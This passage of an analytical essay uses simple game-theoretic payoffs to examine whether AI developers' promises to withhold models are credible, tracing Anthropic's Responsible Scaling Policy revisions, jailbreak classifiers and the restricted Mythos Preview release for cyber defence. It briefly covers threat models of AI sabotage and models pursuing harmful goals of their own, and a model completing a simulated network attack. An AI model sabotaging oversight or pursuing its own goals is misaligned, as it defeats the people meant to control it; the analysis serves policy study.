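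A lender that counts the entrepreneur's benefit as well as its own profit refinances even more readily than one that counts only its own profit. Similarly, a company board that cares about users would be more inclined to release a finished AI model, unless it also counts the harm to outsiders, which the lending model doesn't include.

### Why a rational firm still gives in

The threat to stop fails because the firm ignores what it has already spent, as textbooks say a rational firm should. The argument therefore applies even to a well-run developer that does not put more money into a bad project just because it has already spent so much on it. The bank makes the second loan because it has correctly written off the first. A bank that wrongly insisted on recovering both loans would stop when Π is 1.5. It would lose 1 instead of 0.5 on that project, but its threat would be credible and owners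 of poor projects would stay away.

Foresight doesn't remove the problem either. Kydland and Prescott stress that the poor result is "not due to myopia", since their policymaker considers the whole future at every step. The problem remains because nothing makes a later policymaker consider how people's expectations of its choice affect their earlier decisions.

Developers may also commit the sunk-cost fallacy. A bank unwilling to write off its first loan might lend again when Π is only 0.8, where a rational bank would stop. One sign that developers make this mistake would be that they more readily release models that cost more to develop, even when future sales and harm are the same. Better judgement would save the promises that fail for this reason, but not those that fail because release is more profitable.

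### Computing bills and waiting customers

A developer with a finished model may also have years of computing bills ahead and customers waiting for the product. Unlike the cost of training, both lie in the future, but they affect the decision differently. Each row of the table changes one thing in the basic game, in which releasing a failed model is worth 70 and withholding it is worth 30.

| | Release | Withhold | Advantage of release |
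|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic game** | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| **Counting a past training cost of 80** | −10 | −50 | 40 |
| **Future bill of 50, owed either way** | 20 | −20 | 40 |
| **Future bill of 50, avoided by withholding** | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| **Waiting customers worth an extra 20** | 90 | 30 | 60 |

A bill that the developer must pay whether or not it releases the model doesn't affect the decision, just as a sunk cost doesn't. If the developer can avoid the bill by withholding the model, perhaps because it needs the computers only to serve that model's users, the bill is a reason to withhold it, and in this example it is large enough to make the promise credible. Signing a long contract without the right to cancel therefore weakens the promise, because it turns a cost of release into one that the developer will pay anyway. Such a contract is a commitment device in Schelling's sense, except that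 it commits the developer to releasing the model.

Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November for a planned public share sale, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). It must pay at least $276.2 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

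Some of the rest may be avoidable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to contractual conditions or termination rights, which leaves about 76% without them. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, for example, is for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Leaving would therefore cost Anthropic about three more monthly payments.

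Flexible computing contracts can be expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it told investors cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A developer that wants to be able to stop cheaply may have to pay such a premium throughout, even if every test goes well.

Bills that are the same whether the developer releases or withholds the model can still determine its choice if it can't pay them. Suppose it owes 50 either way and has 15 in cash. If it withholds the model, it ends up 5 short and may lose the whole business, which makes keeping its promise much more costly. It also has less reason to fear lawsuits after a bad release, since it might go bankrupt anyway.

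Anthropic is not close to that position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the first version of the filing, in October, that the company had $131 billion on hand. That is nearly twice the $69.8 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) lists as due in the 12 months after September. Anthropic has other expenses, but it also had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter. It therefore doesn't have to release any particular model in the next year to pay for these contracts.

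Anthropic's compute commitments matter more over several years. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion projected before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). On these figures, holding back one model for a few months looks affordable, but withholding its best models for years does not, unless older models or restricted access could bring in the missing revenue. They might bring in some of it. An earlier draft of the filing predicted that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed the available computing power, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely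 on deals*. In that case, capacity that one model does not use could serve another.

Waiting customers weaken the promise more directly, because the developer gets their money only if it releases the model. They make release more worthwhile, just as the houses in the flood plain made the dams worth building. Withholding a model can also put existing revenue at risk. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Those customers can switch if a rival offers something better while Anthropic's new model is on hold. Anthropic has been trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. To the extent that these payments arrive whether or not the new model comes out, they reduce what the company would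 lose by holding it back.

### Completed stages that strengthen a promise

Sunk costs help a developer keep its promise when the money went to safeguards. In the basic game, the developer broke its promise to repair the model before release when the repair cost 45. If it instead spends 20 on part of the repair before the test, the remaining cost falls to 25. After a failed test, finishing the repair is then worth 75, compared with 70 for immediate release, so the developer keeps its promise.

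This early work would not be worth doing on its own. It lowers the developer's payoff by 20 every time and raises it by 5 only when the model fails, an average gain of 2. But if the work also persuades the audience to believe the promise, and belief is again worth 25, the developer has a net gain of 7 on average. The audience has to be able to see that the work is real, and the safeguards have to suit the problem that the test later finds. Protection against misuse by customers, for instance, may do little about a model that exceeds its instructions.

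Restricted access can also strengthen the promise, but revenue from vetted customers does so only if full release would reduce that revenue. Suppose these customers pay an extra 20. If they would keep paying it after full release, both options gain 20 and release keeps its advantage of 40. If they would stop paying it once everyone had access, withholding is worth 50 against 70 for release, and the advantage falls to 20.

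Internal use has a similar effect only if the model is worth more to the company while rivals and the public don't have it. That may well be true of a model that speeds up research. Rijo quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. But if the model would help the company's research just as much after full release, the company gets that value whether or not it releases the model, so the value doesn't affect the decision.

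## The promise to pause: Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The best-known promise to hold back an AI model dates from September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The policy was the first safety framework from an AI company, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, before any test result had forced it to choose between pausing and going ahead.

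### The pledge and its first revisions

Anthropic sorted its models by ability into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. Level 3, for example, called for stronger protection against misuse and theft once a model could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was going to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic allowed itself an exception for extreme emergencies and later widened it to cover cases where rivals lacked equivalent safeguards, but many readers took the pledge to be binding.

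The pledge covered training as well as release, so in principle it set conditions on every stage. But nobody knew what the most demanding part would require. In explaining the change of policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had defined Levels 2 and 3 in detail and left Level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The changes, listed in the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), mostly gave the company more discretion. It would now make a broader argument that a model was far enough from a capability threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. A model's ability to copy itself and operate without human help would now lead to more testing, not to stronger safeguards as before. Anthropic also extended one of its limits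 on the time between full rounds of tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval made teams hurry their tests. It had recently missed the three-month deadline by three days, as Anthropic (2026) records on the policy's web page. The lapse was trivial, but the extension is an early case of Anthropic finding a rule counterproductive and changing it.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of the policy split the threshold for AI research into two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 2.2 changed the Level 3 security standard in May, the same month Anthropic switched on its Level 3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its model was safe without them, although it had not established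 that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

By early 2026 the AI R&D-4 threshold was causing the same difficulty. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to publish a full argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

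### What version 3.0 removed and what it added

Version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do. It drops the promise to pause until risks are acceptable, except for commitments to delay in certain situations that depend on competitors. Most of the demanding safeguards are now among the recommendations for all leading developers.

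| Ability of AI systems | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon** | Keep or improve its Level 3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| **Helping expert teams make new types of such weapons** | Extend Level 3 safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on the threats | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against theft by states |
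| **Sabotage by AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets** | Report on the systems' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| **Automating or greatly speeding up the work of top research teams** | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and publish risk reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models' own goals |

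Anthropic wrote of the recommendations in the last column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards in the future, though Williams and Freund point out that it did not lower any already in place. It also dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold that it had been finding hard to rule out.

Two new kinds of document partly replace the pledge. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. The goals are not firm commitments, though the company says it will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all its public models and any internal ones that could add significant risk. In them, Anthropic must explain why it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. If its case for going ahead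 depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

A promise to explain a release is much easier to keep than a promise to withhold the model. Suppose that in the release game, bad publicity from a frank report about a failed model lowers the developer's payoff by 5. The developer can publish the report and still release the model, for a payoff of 65 instead of 70, so any penalty above 5 for not publishing is enough to make it publish. The penalty for releasing the model would have to exceed 40 to make the developer withhold it. But the promise to explain also does less to discourage a risky release. Williams and Freund expect that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would cause much less of a stir than breaking a promise to pause.

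Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In version 3.1, released in April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment applies. Any company has that freedom, so outsiders can learn Anthropic's attitude from the statement but can't hold the company to anything. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 narrowed the definition of the threshold for new types of weapon.

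Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest as of early December, redefined the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company acknowledged that this threshold had been difficult to define precisely.

### Karnofsky's case for dropping the pledge

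Holden Karnofsky worked out the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He later joined Anthropic, led the development of version 3.0, and has defended the change in his own name.

Karnofsky's case begins with security. At the higher thresholds, the old policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers, and perhaps to make its misuse safeguards withstand them too. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross those thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such protection in that time without a pause that might last years, or restrictions tight enough to amount to a pause. In its announcement, Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation that has set out five levels of security for model weights. RAND describes Level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority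 operations by the most capable cyber powers, as "currently not possible".

This is good evidence about Level 5, the top level, but according to Williams and Freund, the standard that Anthropic moved from its commitments to its recommendations was Level 4. RAND's verdict on Level 5 doesn't settle whether a company could reach Level 4 in two years without stopping its other work. Outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's judgement of its own engineering to answer that.

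Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic pausing alone would not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models. He thinks some companies not far behind would see the pause as an opportunity. He also does not expect a pause to serve as a warning in the current political climate. He thinks it would instead make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and hire.

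The company's experience with biological risk supports part of this. After switching on the Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic backed an extensive laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped people. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. If Anthropic had paused at the threshold, it would have been asking governments to act on evidence that had not convinced Anthropic itself.

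Williams and Freund agree that the collective problem is real, but they think a pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have spurred others to act. No leading developer had tried a long pause on its own, so both predictions were guesses. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes Anthropic's later proposal for a global mechanism to slow or pause development. The leading laboratories would have to take part, and there would have to be a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

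The remaining part of the argument is that the people who assess a model are under pressure to find that it has not crossed a threshold when finding that it has would have severe consequences. The release game supports this. When a model fails but the result is ambiguous enough to record as a pass, a developer bound to withhold failed models gets 70 if it records a pass and 30 if it records a failure, so it gains 40 from a lenient reading. An unbound developer releases the model in either case and gains nothing by misreading the test. The device that makes the promise credible therefore also makes the test less reliable, at least while the developer marks its own test.

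Anthropic dealt with this by removing the consequence. It could instead have kept the consequence and let someone with nothing to gain from a pass judge the results. Karnofsky answers that no established organisations do that work yet, and that Anthropic is trying out external reviews before its policy requires them.

Someone could accept all of this and still want the pledge back. Karnofsky thinks a company should seek the largest reduction in risk for each unit of harm to its business, and that rules that are very harmful to the business but bring modest benefits discredit the whole effort. A person who thinks nobody may impose more than a small risk of catastrophe, however much avoiding it would hurt them, would not weigh risk against harm to the business in this way, and would treat the discovery that adequate security requires a long pause as a reason to pause.

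### What the critics had understood

Much of the anger was about what Anthropic's staff had told people. One critic recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Other critics said that people had relied on the pledge when choosing jobs. Williams and Freund, who came to view the new policy fairly favourably, also write that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

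Karnofsky replies that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core aim. He had hoped that companies' policies would prepare the way for regulation that bound everyone, and his early writing allowed for exceptions. He concedes that the first version gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and wishes it had not. He also says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. The critic answers that the employees had mentioned no such exceptions. Both accounts may be accurate, since the person who designed a policy and the colleagues who explained it to outsiders can understand it differently. In the release game, however, the audience can act only on what it hears, and these people heard a promise to withhold.

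Another objection would apply even if every employee had chosen their words carefully. If a company can rewrite its commitment whenever it dislikes the consequences, it will pause only if its leaders think pausing is a good idea. On this view, nobody could ever tell from the policy when Anthropic would stop.

Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. He began pressing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He wants changes to remain somewhat difficult, though less so than this one was. A year's delay would certainly obstruct a developer that fails a test and wants to release the model next month, but it does little to constrain one that foresees, two years ahead, a threshold that would make its promise burdensome, because that developer has time to revise the policy before the promise takes effect. Anthropic's leaders saw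 such thresholds coming about two years ahead.

Critics also asked why Anthropic did not keep the pledge and use its exception if necessary. Karnofsky grants that this would not obviously have been wrong. He prefers the change partly because safety teams have to plan, and they can't work towards both goals they might reach and a standard that would require a pause. Williams and Freund add that a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that its own model adds little risk, even when it adds a lot. They conclude that admitting the constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow. But they worry that other developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the retreat without the new reports.

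Karnofsky insists that the revision does not mean Anthropic will go ahead however high the risk. He can imagine circumstances in which it should pause alone, and has written some down privately, but he has little confidence that anyone can define them well enough in advance to commit to them. This is a reasonable defence of discretion, but it also confirms the critics' description of how Anthropic would make the decision.

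### Three readings of the pledge

The threat to pause may never have been credible. Williams and Freund had always thought a pause unlikely, and Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would slow down much because of such a policy. In the basic release game, an unbound developer also releases the model, since it gets 70 from release and 30 from withholding. Still, breaking the promise must have carried some penalty, because an empty promise would be no burden to leave in place, and Karnofsky describes the old policy as a daily burden that he spent a year trying to lift. In the game, any penalty between 0 and 40 is too small to make the developer withhold the model but large enough to make it want to be rid of the promise.

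It is also possible that the threat was credible in 2023 and that the payoffs then changed. Suppose that releasing a failed model would at first have brought in revenue of only 60, with the usual 30 of harm to the developer and a penalty of 10 for breaking its word. Release would be worth 20 and withholding 30, so the developer would keep its promise. When revenue rises to 100, release is worth 60 and it no longer would. (These numbers, like the others in the game, are invented.)

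Anthropic's own account partly resembles this reading. The company had hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the danger and governments would help coordinate safeguards. A pause would then have been more useful, and Anthropic would have been less likely to be pausing alone. Instead, it says, government policy shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Karnofsky notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak.

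But backward induction uses the payoffs at the time a promise must be kept, and some of these changes were foreseeable. A company that trains ever more capable models in order to sell them expects those models to earn more, so anyone who considered this in 2023 should already have doubted the pledge. The political change was harder to predict, which may explain why well-informed people believed the pledge, but relying on it was still risky.

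The last reading is that the threat was meant to make Anthropic prepare. Karnofsky says one of the original goals was to create pressure to get safeguards ready in time. That pressure did not require an ironclad commitment, only the embarrassment of falling short of a standard the company had set for itself. Anthropic likewise lists an "internal forcing function" first among the ways it hoped the policy would work. Both statements date from after the decision to drop the pledge, and a company that never had to carry out its threat has an obvious interest in this explanation. There is, however, some evidence of what the policy did inside the company.

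### How an empty threat can still get safeguards built

The evidence concerns jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to give help its developer has tried to block. To meet the Level 3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers. These are separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and stop exchanges on subjects such as biological weapons. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy, and he believes Anthropic's models would not otherwise have become so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects.

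Besides the people who built the classifiers, Anthropic needed other teams to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run and update them. Someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption, and partners that offered the models on their own platforms needed the same protection. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common target, and a senior official responsible for it could follow decisions across departments. After Anthropic published a report on these safeguards in May 2025, staff who considered loosening them would point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next report.

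All this evidence comes from people who worked on the policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. Some other companies introduced similar classifiers. Anthropic counts this as a sign of its influence, but it might also mean that the work would have happened anyway. Karnofsky is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks in these areas was worth the effort. Still, his account is specific about who did what, and the release game shows why it could be right even if Anthropic's leaders would never have paused.

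Suppose a developer knows that its next model will fail the test without new safeguards and pass with them. If it builds them, it earns 100 minus their cost. If it does not, it can release the failed model for 70, or withhold it for 30. Now let it promise to withhold a failed model, with a penalty of 20 in embarrassment and lost trust if it breaks its word. Releasing the failed model is then worth 50, which is still more than 30, so the threat to withhold is not credible. But the promise changes what the developer does before the test:

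| Cost of safeguards | Payoff from building them | Payoff from releasing without them, no promise | Payoff from releasing without them, after a promise | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25** | 75 | 70 | 50 | None: it builds them anyway |
| **45** | 55 | 70 | 50 | It builds them because of the promise |
| **80** | 20 | 70 | 50 | It still releases without them, and pays the penalty |

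In general, the developer builds the safeguards if they cost less than 30 + *F*, where 30 is the harm it would bear from releasing a faulty model and *F* is the penalty. A penalty far too small to stop a release can therefore justify a good deal of preparation, because a developer with safeguards ready avoids both the harm and the penalty.

Doubt about the leadership's intentions adds to the incentive to prepare. If there is a one-in-four chance that the leaders would withhold the model, being unprepared is worth only 45 on average, and the developer would spend up to 55 on safeguards. Staff who believe that the pledge binds the company have even more reason to prepare. Part of the pledge's force may therefore have come from the belief that the critics now call mistaken, and the people who joined the company because of it bore some of the burden.

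The table also fits the cases where the policy worked badly. On security, Karnofsky thinks it sped up useful work but drew attention to a few measures, such as limits on how much data could leave the company's systems, when broader protection might have been worth more. For the higher levels, he saw no achievable target. Anthropic was then in the table's bottom row, where a developer does better by dropping the promise in advance than by building the safeguards or breaking its word, as long as revising the promise harms it less than the penalty would. Karnofsky concludes that a goal meant to motivate a company should be ambitious but achievable.

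The 2023 pledge contained two promises in one sentence. At Level 3, where safeguards were feasible, Anthropic kept its promise to have them ready before release. It had also promised to stop if safeguards were not feasible, but it withdrew that promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

### Goals and delays without the pledge

If the promise to pause worked because Anthropic wanted to avoid embarrassment, the public goals in the Roadmap should have some of the same effect without any threat to pause. Early results are encouraging, but the two goals Anthropic had met by April 2026 were fairly easy. It had launched its experimental security projects and written an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve safeguards.

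Anthropic also set a harder goal, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic built an automated system to do this and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success when it set the goal in February, so meeting it was not a formality. But Anthropic chose the target and judged the result, and meeting the goal did not require holding back a product.

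In November Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first major phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

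Anthropic had separately postponed the general release of some finished models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic's classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

No published pledge required Anthropic to do any of this, so a developer can evidently find delay worthwhile without one. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is only weak evidence that investors did not object to the delay, because it covers one morning's trading and Nolan describes rumours that weekend of a breakthrough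 at the company. Anthropic also expected to finish the work it had paused for. The old pledge would have been hardest to keep when the company had no such expectation.

Amodei's position on that case is close to Karnofsky's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He attaches no test to this, so outsiders could not tell whether the condition had been met.

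Amodei's new commitment on research is much smaller and easier to check. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Amodei wants lawmakers to enact an industry-wide framework that includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

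## Restricted access before general release: Claude Mythos Preview

While Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it kept selling its older ones. A developer can also earn money from the model it is holding back by offering it to vetted users. So far in the release game, restricted access has been a permanent substitute for full release, with a payoff of 30. When restricted access is a temporary stage, it makes a promise to delay easier to keep, but it can make a promise to withhold harder to keep.

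In the basic game, a developer facing a repair that costs 25 and might not work tries it only if the chance of success is above five in six. Suppose that vetted users pay 20 while it tries (an invented figure, like the others in the game). A successful repair then leaves the developer with 95 and an unsuccessful one with 65, so with a chance of success *r* the attempt is worth

95*r* + 65(1 − *r*) = 65 + 30*r*

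Immediate release is still worth 70, so the developer now tries the repair whenever *r* is above one in six. If the repair fails, the developer is back at the last gate, choosing between payoffs of 70 and 30.

By then full release may look even more attractive, because vetted users talk about their results and this attracts new customers. If those customers are worth an extra 20, the quick repair keeps its advantage of 5, because both options end in full release. But the penalty needed to make the developer withhold the model for good rises from 40 to 60.

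Restricted access also gives the developer information, mostly about what the model can do. Vetted users have little reason to attack its safeguards, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards would withstand attacks after general release.

### Why defenders might go first

If a model is good at finding flaws in software, restricted access also lets maintainers of important programs fix them before attackers get the same tool. Landolt and colleagues work out when the benefits of this head start outweigh its drawbacks.

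In their game, attackers and defenders race over each flaw. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it has. A step with a one-in-four chance takes four weeks on average, so adding up the average waits gives the time for the whole sequence. For a single flaw, the paper's estimates imply these averages:

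| | Attackers have an exploit after | Defenders ship a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sides have Claude Opus 4.6** | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| **Both sides have Mythos Preview** | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| **Only defenders have Mythos Preview** | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the better model to everyone speeds up both sides but doubles the attackers' lead, from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Giving it to defenders first puts them 1.5 weeks ahead. Withholding it from everyone leaves the attackers in front, and the laboratory loses income as well. (The full game also lets attackers work backwards from a shipped patch to the flaw it repairs.)

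The laboratory's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a penalty for every week it keeps the model from attackers. Landolt and colleagues set that penalty at 0.05, on a scale where one week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw does 1 unit of damage. With two flaws, the laboratory does best with a head start of 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release, this improves defenders' welfare by 3.48 and adds a delay penalty of 24 × 0.05 = 1.20. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. When the researchers varied their estimates of the models' abilities, some head start was best for Mythos Preview in 95% of the runs.

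The estimates are uncertain because they come from a panel of five simulated experts, all played by the language model GPT-5.1, which converted test scores into weekly chances of success. The result also depends on assuming that the laboratory counts the defenders' losses as its own. If it counted only a third of them, it would gain 1.16 from the 24-week head start and lose 1.20, so it would prefer to release immediately, although a shorter head start might still be worthwhile.

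Landolt and colleagues assume that defenders make the best use of their time. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that defenders' effort depends on incentives. A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. Policy sets how long the bank has exclusive access to the AI model and the amount of liability for harm from a breach.

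More liability makes the bank defend itself more vigorously. But an attacker who expects the flaws to disappear will hurry, and the extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents. Partial liability can therefore be best even when the bank has a head start. The best level of liability is at least as high with a longer head start as with a shorter one, since the bank can respond to the stronger incentive while the attacker still has no access. The analysis applies when the bank's initial exposure is small.

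The best combination of timing and liability can involve withholding the model, staging access or releasing it immediately, depending on the circumstances. When wide availability is very valuable, it can justify both a shorter head start and weaker liability. Gans also finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access is the best policy in more circumstances, though the head start need not be longer.

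Neither model tests whether a developer would keep a promise. Landolt and colleagues assume that the laboratory commits to a head start before the race begins and then sticks to it. Gans asks only which timing would be best as policy. A developer may also restrict access out of self-interest, so the restriction alone is little evidence that it keeps its promises. However, Anthropic also made statements about when the restriction would end, which outsiders can compare with what it did.

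### The announcement of April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that can find software flaws and write working exploits with little human help. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, and it completed every step in three of ten attempts.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic wrote: "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available." The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog and judged the restriction a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic said it eventually wanted users to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", meaning models of about the same ability. Before that, it needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, which would partly make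 up for how little it could learn about misuse from vetted users.

In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic gave the large increase in capabilities as the reason for its decision. In the passage, Anthropic stated only a present intention about one named model and a hope for its class. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) described a firmer commitment, in which the company refused to release Mythos publicly until safeguards could control its most dangerous capabilities. "We do not plan to" leaves Anthropic free to change its plan, and a developer can make progress on safeguards without finishing them.

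Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations through Project Glasswing, for defensive security work on their own software and on open-source software. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations also got access at launch. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

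The programme was not an obvious source of profit at first, because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. But waiting may have cost Anthropic little, because for part of that spring it may not have had a product it could sell widely. It had described Mythos Preview as very expensive to run and said it was making the model more efficient before any full release.

### What the head start achieved

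Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared firms in the programme with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Firms with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws as before, an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and repaired reported flaws just as quickly. Outside researchers who had worked only on those firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. So some of the benefit probably spread to firms that never had the model.

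Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the firms' disclosed flaws within a month. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws; the number exploited did not change, so there is no sign yet of fewer attacks overall. Attackers made no visible use of the extra disclosures, although there had been serious worry that they would. Anthropic also chose the firms, and Mosk could not see whether users installed the patches.

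Patching soon became the bottleneck. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic had probably missed some patches, but several maintainers said they were short of capacity and some asked the company to slow down. This fits the game by Landolt and colleagues, in which the speed of writing and testing patches most influences the outcome. The shortage of capacity also limits what liability could do, since a volunteer with no spare time can't respond to a stronger incentive.

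Both formal models assume that attackers cannot use the new AI model during the head start. CSIS's *Who Pays?* mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos despite the restrictions. Attackers might also turn to a rival's model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), it passed 71.4% of the UK institute's expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos. Mythos Preview kept a clear lead on an exploit-writing test cited by Mosk, scoring 57.2 against 40.7. The public version of GPT-5.5 also restricted high-risk uses. The head start was probably real, but shorter and less secure than a game with only one laboratory implies.

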